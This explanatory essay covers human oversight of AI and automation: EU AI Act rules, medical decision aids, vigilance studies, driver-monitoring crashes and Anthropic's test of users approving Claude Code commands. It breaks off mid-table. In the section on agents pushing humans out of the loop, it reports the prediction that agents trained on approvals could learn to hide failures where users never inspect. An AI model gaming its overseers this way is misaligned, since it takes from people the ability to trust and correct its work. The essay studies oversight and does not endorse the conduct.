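The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system.

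Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to make the final decision, so an officer in the automatic design might satisfy it. Baum and Laux see this as a possible strength, since a well-prepared supervisor may protect claimants better than an officer who signs every decision without thinking. A supporter of hearings would disagree, because a claimant whose file nobody opened has had no chance to speak to anyone.

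The article does require human confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by their face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check as disproportionate in police work, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive somebody of their liberty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police still may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely because a system that searches recorded material has identified them.

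As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
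| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. A benefits office that installs software in the summer of 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for three years before Article 14 applies.

### Insurance denials and weapons

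California has a much more specific rule for health insurance. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), in force since January 2025, covers insurers that use software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues involved may do so. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

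This rule is directional and reflects the argument from missing facts. The statute also bars software from basing its determination solely on data about a group of patients, which again emphasizes the individual case. The law allows review as well as reservation, so a clinician may see the software's assessment before deciding. It specifies what the clinician must consider but sets no minimum time for doing so.

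The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as issued in January 2023, requires that weapon systems allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons under conditions that include realistic testing. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

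A commander may therefore exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. By the removal test, that commander is in the loop for the decision to activate it but not for each strike. The US government took a stricter position on nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. The difference makes sense because using nuclear weapons is about as severe and irreversible as a decision can be, while a missile defence battery may have only seconds to respond. But the directive leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" to the people who apply it.

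### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from various governments. Some restrict decisions made by software alone. Others require that officials be free to overrule the software, or that their involvement be meaningful.

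Green's first claim is that people can't do what these policies require of officials, which is to notice a tool's mistakes and correct them without adding too many of their own. Green argues from experiments and field studies that people often defer to bad advice and reject good advice, even when told to use their discretion. An earlier study by Green and Yiling Chen, which Baum and Laux cite, found that risk scores can make people's decisions less accurate and less fair.

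The second claim is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. If critics object that the tool is inaccurate or biased, the agency can reply that an official makes the final decision. If the official then makes a bad decision with the tool's help, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. In that case, oversight has shielded the tool from criticism but has not protected the people affected by the decision.

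In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings its vendor kept secret, when sentencing offenders. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and forbade judges to let it determine the sentence. Those conditions satisfied the court, but they did not ensure that a judge who had seen a high score could disregard it.

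Green would require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

In the benefits office, a manager who tells the council that an officer will check every refusal would now also need evidence, perhaps from a trial on past claims, that officers working at the planned speed catch enough of the software's mistakes.

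This is a strong proposal, but it doesn't address every reason for having a person decide. A hearing can be worth having even if the officer catches no more errors than the software would. For that purpose, a test should check whether the officer listens and can change the result, which a count of detected errors wouldn't measure. The agency also shouldn't have to prove that the new arrangement is flawless. Officers without software make mistakes too, so the new arrangement should be compared with how they perform now.

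### Can the law supply the missing conditions?

Defenders of oversight reply that the typical experiment tests inexperienced people, so its findings of poor oversight may not apply to trained ones. According to Gaube and colleagues, an organisation must provide time, resources and clear responsibilities as well as training. On this view, the law should require those conditions and enforce them.

The AI Act's provisions on preparation are fairly good. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Article 14 requires providers to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, although people who know about a bias may still fail to resist it. The 2026 changes weakened a more general duty on organisations, which once had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI and now need only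 take measures to support that literacy.

The Act clearly requires that overseers have authority and be able to override the system in any particular case. However, McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that the systems in which overseers work penalise the person who overrides. An officer who reverses many refusals may fall behind on the day's target, and neither article protects that officer from a poor performance review.

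Time is the weakest point, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions how long an overseer should have for a case. A claimant's lawyer could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" without time to read, or that time is part of the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. The organisation could answer that Article 26 also leaves it free to organise its own resources. An officer who must review 200 proposed refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That is plainly inadequate if a file takes ten minutes to read, but neither article clearly forbids it.

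Enforcement is also unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Official technical standards could narrow the choice, since a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act. But the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that compliance teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

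An agency could test its officers before launch without waiting for a standard. It could give them a few hundred past claims at the pace it intends to require, include some proposals it knows are wrong, and count how many of those they catch. If they catch too few at two minutes a file, it could try again at ten. This would come close to the evidence Green wants and would give an estimate of how much time officers need, which the Act doesn't specify.

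## The case for a machine that aids a person

When software proposes refusing a claim and an officer has two minutes to rule on it, the officer has the final say but has hardly worked on the claim. Advocates of machine aids would leave the claim with the officer and give the software smaller jobs, such as finding a missing payslip or checking the arithmetic.

Advocates of machines that aid a person argue that someone who does the work already knows its current state. A doctor who has just examined a patient can act at once, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators first had to get a feel for the process. The work also keeps the doctor in practice without special drills. Responsibility is simpler too, because the person who acted can explain why. These benefits depend on the person really doing the work, so advocates pay close attention to what a tool shows and when.

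### From Licklider to the medical associations

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) gave the classic account of the idea. He had kept a record of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. In one case, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. The experimenters had measured the noise in different ways, so he spent several hours making their figures comparable. It then took him only seconds to see what he needed to know.

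Licklider admitted that one person's diary was an inadequate sample, but he drew a division of labour from it. People would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria, evaluate results and handle very unlikely situations. Computers would search, calculate, plot graphs and test models against data. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but in a "clearly secondary" position. He contrasted this partnership with systems meant to be fully automatic, in which people did whatever the designers had failed to automate, a complaint that Bainbridge also made 23 years later.

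Licklider thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of its work. He guessed that people would have about 15 years to use the partnership before then, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500". His argument was therefore about an interim in which computers were poor at diagnosis, and language models have since become good at it.

Computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated this question in 1997, as Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) describe in their textbook *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*. Maes favoured software agents that learn a user's habits and take over tasks unprompted. Shneiderman preferred powerful tools under the user's direct control, because users can predict what such tools will do and don't lose their skills. They eventually agreed that users should be able to control agents directly.

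Medical associations are now among the most prominent defenders of machines that aid a person. When the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its first AI policy in 2018, one of its board members said that a clinician and AI together could outperform either alone. The association's recent language is more modest. It now calls AI "an augmenting tool that complements human judgment" and wants even autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Its members have experience to draw on, since Healthcare News reports that 81 percent of physicians in its 2026 survey used AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023.

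The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) also prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which it defines as AI that supports human capabilities. But its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* adds that the term reinforces the physician's role as "the final decision-maker", and requires a physician to review all AI outputs before they shape care. It also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently. Supporting a person, submitting every output to a physician and working independently are three different arrangements. For example, an alarm that calls a nurse to a patient is an aid, but it shapes care before any physician has reviewed it.

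### Six forms of aid

| Form | How it enters the work | What the person must still do | The error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Interrupts when a reading crosses a limit | Find the cause and respond | Taking silence to mean that all is well |
| Mark on an image | Appears over the image on the screen | Judge the marked spot and search everywhere else | Neglecting the unmarked areas |
| Ranked list | Offers several possible answers | Compare them and think of others | Forgetting an answer that isn't on the list |
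| Recommendation | Offers one answer | Decide whether it fits this case | Accepting a wrong answer |
| Draft | Supplies a finished text or program | Check its contents and look for gaps | Signing something false because it reads well |
| Second opinion | Arrives after the person has answered | Settle any disagreement | Giving up a right answer, or treating an echo as confirmation |

Alarms, marks and lists mainly lead to omission errors, because they draw attention to some things and away from others. Recommendations and drafts mainly lead to commission errors, though a draft can also cause omissions. If a patient mentions chest pain in passing and the software leaves it out of the visit note, the note will still read well, and the next doctor won't know that anything is missing. The American Medical Association's delegates, worried about errors in AI-written notes, recommended training before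 doctors use AI in the medical record.

A small change in a tool can change the person's role. As Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta note, a spell-checker that highlights a word leaves the correction to the writer. If the software changes the word by itself, the writer becomes a backup supervisor who has to notice bad corrections. Pilots can ignore a system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, but some systems take control if the pilot fails to act, which makes the machine the backup for the person.

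### Who answers first

Designers care whether the person or the aid answers first because of anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or idea to pull later judgments towards it. A doctor who sees "pneumonia" at the top of the aid's list may read the rest of the file as a test of pneumonia, and stop looking once enough of it fits. Writing down a diagnosis first, such as "pulmonary embolism", makes the doctor confront any disagreement with the list. It also gives the doctor practice and records what the doctor thought unaided.

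Letting the machine go first still has advantages. Its list may bring up a rare disease while the doctor can still ask the patient about it, and the doctor doesn't have to do the whole job before getting any help. People can also become attached to an answer once they have written it down, so the machine's opinion may come too late to change their minds if it comes second.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a diagnostic tool based on the language model GPT-4 with 70 US doctors. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote their answers first and then pasted them into the tool along with the case. The tool also produced a table showing where doctor and model agreed or disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Both orders improved scores compared with conventional resources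 such as medical databases.

The trial showed that the model can anchor too when the doctor goes first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3 percent of the time when the model had. The designers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but this didn't always work. A doctor may therefore mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation when the model has partly copied the doctor's answers.

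This problem looks easier to fix than human anchoring. A doctor who has seen the model's answer cannot be made to forget it, but the software could analyse the case in a separate session and save the result before reading the doctor's answer.

Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, go further and keep both judgments independent. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and a machine each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. If they disagreed on a fifth of 1,000 cases, this would take 1,200 human judgments instead of 1,000. The first person also gets no help from the machine, which acts more like a fellow panel member than an aid.

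### Evidence or a conclusion

The usual tool gives a recommendation and then explains why it is right, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". But a tool can produce a justification for a wrong answer as well as a right one, and a busy person can adopt the answer without reading the justification.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The tool may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any. The person picks a hypothesis, asks for the evidence for and against it, and may compare it with a rival. Designers expect this to reduce blind acceptance because the person must combine the evidence before there is an answer to accept.

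*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to photographs of skin, and shows positive and negative evidence for several diagnoses. It uses a measure called the weight of evidence. For a feature such as an irregular border and a hypothesis such as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, this is

weight = log [P(border if melanoma) / P(border if not melanoma)].

The logarithm of the odds after seeing a feature is the logarithm of the odds before seeing it plus the feature's weight. Suppose irregular borders are four times as common in melanomas as in other spots. For a patient whose chance of melanoma was 10 percent, seeing irregular borders raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of about 31 percent. If family history and a recent change in the spot had already put the chance at 50 percent, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a chance of 80 percent. The photograph is equally informative in both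 cases, but the conclusions differ because the doctor knows something that isn't in the photograph. A tool that reported only "31 percent" would hide how the earlier odds and the evidence from the photograph were combined.

Giving people evidence has its own risks. A doctor may wrongly count two features that usually occur together, such as an irregular border and an irregular shape, as independent pieces of evidence. The doctor may also never ask about the right hypothesis. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which tested this approach, found that participants focused more on the tool's evidence than on their own background knowledge. This is a concern because the main attraction of the design is that people can add what they know.

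Some tools do more than present evidence but stop short of giving a verdict. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared a recommended treatment with a set of options to consider and a set of options to avoid. Telling a doctor what to avoid can mislead, even though it leaves every other option open. When the AI wrongly warned against good plans, the share of participants choosing them fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

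### The cost of keeping a person at work

The most obvious objection to an aid is that every case still needs a person, which limits how much labour it can save. If preparation takes 85 percent of a job, as Licklider's diary suggests, and a machine makes it five times as fast, the job takes 32 percent of its former time, so one person can do about three times as much. Even if preparation became instant, the remaining 15 percent would limit the gain to less than sevenfold. Waymo's remote workers, by contrast, each cover dozens of vehicles. An aid will therefore usually cost more for work that a machine does safely by itself, and its advocates need to show that the person's contribution is worth the money.

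Checking advice can also take longer than doing without it. Let t be the time a task takes unaided, c the time needed to check the machine's draft and q the chance that the person has to discard the draft and start again. The draft saves time only if

c + q × t < t.

An officer who needs ten minutes to assess a claim and seven to check a draft saves an average of one minute per claim if a fifth of the drafts are useless, but loses a minute if two fifths are.

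Designers can make a machine's answers easier to check. A programmer can run tests on a draft program, and a doctor can quickly look up a guideline if the tool names the page. The American Medical Association wants decision tools to show their data sources and how strong the medical evidence is. A person can save time by skipping the check, but then the machine is in effect making the decision.

### How an aid becomes the decision-maker

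Suppose a clinic adopts a tool like the one in Everett's trial. At first the tool is clearly an aid. The doctors spend ten minutes on each case and write down three possible diagnoses before they read the tool's critique. They know their cases well enough to catch its mistakes, as one doctor in the trial did when the model described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever.

After a few months the doctors begin each case with the tool's list, because it is usually good. Cases close faster, so the manager cuts the time for each one to four minutes. The doctors can now approve or change the top diagnosis, but they no longer have time to work out their own. If the tool breaks down, the clinic can't keep to its schedule. Nobody has changed the software, but the doctors have become final decision-makers.

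The following year, the clinic lets the tool order blood tests for its top diagnosis unless a doctor cancels them within fifteen minutes. The orders now go out even if the doctor is at lunch, so for blood tests the doctor is a backup supervisor. This change is easy to date because somebody had to alter a setting, but the clinic may not have noticed the earlier one, which happened through habit and scheduling.

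Records won't necessarily show it either. The WMA wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to final decisions, but a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous as a low rate of overrides. Licklider anticipated that when a computer suggests what a person was already inclined to do, it would be hard to separate their contributions. The clinic would learn more by turning the tool off for one morning a month while keeping the usual schedule. If the doctors can't get through their cases properly without it, the clinic should either give them more time or stop calling the tool an aid.

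### Whether the person makes the result worse

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, keeping people in or on the loop to correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Physicians Practice, 2026). They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

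In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, says that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. This is a reasonable defence of doctors but a weaker argument for giving them aids, because a hospital could let software make the diagnoses and leave doctors to talk with patients. *Beyond autonomy*, which calls for AI "teammates" instead of AI doctors, cites a Stanford study in which a system built from the best individual AI agents had a diagnostic accuracy of 67.7 percent, down from 77.4. That result is a reason for caution about combining AI agents, but it doesn't show that adding a doctor would help.

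In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, in which hospitals measure and try to improve processes associated with good outcomes. Diagnosis is one such process, but a patient who gets the right diagnosis and never takes the medicine may be no better off. A machine that is better at diagnosis has therefore not yet been shown to provide better care.

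Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims: that a person does better with an aid than without it (augmentation), and that the two together do better than either alone (synergy). BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) presents the "fundamental theorem" of informatics as contradicted by cases in which AI alone outperformed doctors who had access to the same AI. But Charles Friedman, who proposed that theorem in 2009, claimed only augmentation. An advocate of aids could therefore accept Emanuel's evidence, but would have to say how many additional wrong diagnoses are worth accepting to keep doctors in practice and answerable for their decisions.

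## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Advocates of all three roles expect a person to catch some of the machine's errors. The catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that the person notices and corrects, measures how often this happens. Overall accuracy can mislead, because an officer who never opens a file and always agrees with software that is right on 98 claims in 100 will be right on 98 claims in 100 too.

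AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Experiments support the warning, but the rate at which people catch errors ranges from about one in twenty to well over half, depending on the task and how the error reaches them.

### Waiting for something rare

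During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. About 24 times an hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15 percent of these double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and roughly a quarter in each half-hour after that.

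Mackworth also found that observers' performance did not decline if they were told after each signal whether they had caught it, or if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

Later researchers questioned whether observers had become worse at seeing signals or less willing to report them. An observer who becomes less willing to press the key will miss more signals and raise fewer false alarms, even if they can see the pointer as well as before. The two explanations call for different remedies. A manager could make operators more willing to report by promising not to blame anyone for a false alarm, but that would do little for operators who are exhausted.

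Real failures are usually much rarer than Mackworth's double jumps, and people miss more things when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had participants look for a tool among overlapping objects, somewhat like a baggage screener. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

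Supervision can still help after a machine improves, even if the supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. If a machine errs on 10 percent of cases and the supervisor misses 16 percent of the errors, 1.6 percent of all cases go wrong. If an improved machine errs on 1 percent and the supervisor misses 30 percent of those errors, only 0.3 percent of cases go wrong, so fewer people are affected. The danger is that a manager will count on the old catch rate of 84 percent for the new machine.

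Supervisors also have to understand what they see. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) pooled 18 experiments that varied how much of a task the machine did. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked properly. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation tended to do worse and to know less about the situation. These problems were most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information.

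That result favours aids over backup supervision, but it may not hold everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). These operators have years of training and work in crews, unlike the students in many laboratory experiments, so the drawbacks of automation may depend heavily on who is supervising it.

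Training isn't always enough, though. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe how crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system went from operating the system to supervising it. In both Gulf wars, the system engaged ballistic missiles automatically while its crew monitored it. Its successes came with what the researchers call an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks. A crew member who sees a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile has very little time to question the label, and needs independent knowledge of what else is flying nearby.

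### Drivers who were looking

The most detailed evidence on supervisors comes from driving. When a Level 3 car requests a takeover, its software has already detected the problem. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested such requests in a simulator, giving drivers either five or seven seconds' notice (*"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, 2013). Drivers with less time decided sooner, but their decisions were generally worse.

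Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over from an automated car. In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent and drivers could take over at their own pace. A car that allows only enough time for the average driver would not give slower drivers enough. Drivers who have taken the wheel may also not yet understand the traffic around them.

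In a Level 2 car, the driver may get no request to take over and must notice the failure unaided. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Near the end, the car failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had explained the system's limits, but some drivers still expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

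A supervisor can therefore see the danger and still miss the machine's error, which is its failure to brake. Until quite late, a car that won't brake looks much the same from the driver's seat as one that is about to.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two fatal crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets them take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. Three people in the stationary vehicles died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before the impact.

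The San Antonio driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A camera recorded where the driver looked during the final five seconds, as the car travelled about 550 feet.

| Where the driver looked, in order | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Ford's monitoring system classified this driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could avoid every warning while looking at the road only about 4 percent of the time. The San Antonio driver received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time looked back at the road long enough to meet the system's requirement. The NTSB estimates that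 the driver spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. It also showed a rectangular object, probably a phone, in the driver's hand at the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something held up in front of the windscreen. This driver was also impaired and driving at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone, so the crash is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio.

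Moments before each collision, another car had swerved around the same stationary vehicle, which suggests that an alert driver had some chance of avoiding it. That chance may have been slim, since the driver who swerved in Philadelphia lost control and hit the roadside barriers. The investigators concluded that the emergency braking in both Fords was unlikely to cope with a stationary vehicle at that speed in the dark. The driver was supposed to step in when the automation reached its limits, and the camera was supposed to detect when the driver stopped paying attention, but it measured only where the driver's eyes pointed.

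The two crashes show that a driver can satisfy a monitoring system without supervising, though they can't show how often drivers fail as supervisors. Victor's test-track study shows that even a driver who is watching may respond too late.

### The fiftieth request

A final decision-maker has to respond to every proposal the machine makes, rather than wait for something to happen, so a person at least sees each error. But they also see all the proposals that are fine, which can make the errors harder to notice.

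In the most extreme cases, people spend too little time on each decision to check it. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the requests for mismatches between diagnosis and treatment, and the doctors signed them off in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures. California's rule that a clinician must decide would have little effect at that speed, because the clinician would have no time to compare the refusal with the patient's records.

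High approval rates are harder to interpret. Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, d the catch rate and f the share of good proposals that the person rejects by mistake. The overall rejection rate is then

r = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

Suppose an officer rejects 3 percent of proposals. If 3 percent are wrong, the officer may be catching every error and never rejecting a good proposal. But if only 0.5 percent are wrong and the officer catches a tenth of them, nearly all of the officer's rejections are mistakes. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so only a test with known errors can show how well the officer spots them.

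The AI company Anthropic ran such a test on people who approve the actions of Claude Code, an agent that writes software. The agent used to ask before it ran most commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. For the test, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

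The testers caught the command 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The testers also added little to the automated check. The check stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, or 5 percent, which is well below their average. Together, they would have stopped 943. The commands the software missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

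Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they had less reason to read each command than a developer who might delete a company's database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones each side would have blocked.

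Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same thing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and people who work on riskier projects may prefer to approve commands themselves.

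Many users had already stopped acting as final decision-makers. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval requests, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Most of those rules were broad enough to approve almost any command.

People examine some proposals more closely than others. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39 percent of the time, but they rejected single commands only 3 percent of the time. Some of the rejected plans surely reflected a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Still, users can compare a plan with what they wanted, and it comes up once, whereas a command is one of dozens and is often hard to judge without knowing what came before.

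### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these failures follow from how companies design agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer." Users have to pursue their own goals while checking an agent's plans, tools and intermediate results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for approval, users stop paying attention to what they approve.

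Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when no test covers the error.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the machine worse. Developers often train models on people's approvals. A tired user may approve a confident summary without reading the work behind it, and if the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour more confident summaries. Over time, the agent's output could become easier to approve without becoming more correct. An agent that learned which parts of its work users never inspect might even leave its failures there. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues only predict this effect and don't measure it in a deployed agent.

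One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine evaluates a document, while someone using an agent must authorise actions in a sequence that is still running. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

Anthropic's test partly supports the argument. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent later, a drop that approval fatigue would produce. But they missed most of the commands even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Breaks and rotation could at best restore the early rate. To do much better, a designer would have to change what people see and how often the agent asks for their approval.

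Anthropic's new default reduces how often the agent asks for approval. An automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking for approval. The user is mostly a backup supervisor and faces the difficulties of waiting for something rare. But a request that follows a block gives the user a reason to look closely, unlike the fiftieth routine request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

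### Bad advice to people who do the work

People who use an aid can miss its errors, even though they should be in the best position to spot them because they have already looked at the case. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* with students on a simulated flying task. Some had only their instruments, which were always right, while others also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about 65 percent of the students followed the recommendation.

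Doctors do better than that, at least with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the experimenters put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

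Other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with faulty advice 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because half the recommendations in the second group were fine. If both groups did equally well on the three untouched cases, the whole difference came from the other three, where a wrong recommendation lowered scores by about 23 points per case before adjustment. But the second group could have done better or worse on the untouched cases. For example, doctors who spotted one error may have distrusted good advice later. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70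 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so a wrong recommendation presumably had an even larger effect on the doctors who read it.

Even so, most of the leading diagnoses in the faulty-advice group were right. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but these doctors caught errors far more often than the testers who approved commands, perhaps because they had more than ten minutes for each case and had to write down their reasoning.

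Experience helps people notice when the machine is wrong, but they can still miss its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The experimenters had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
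|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
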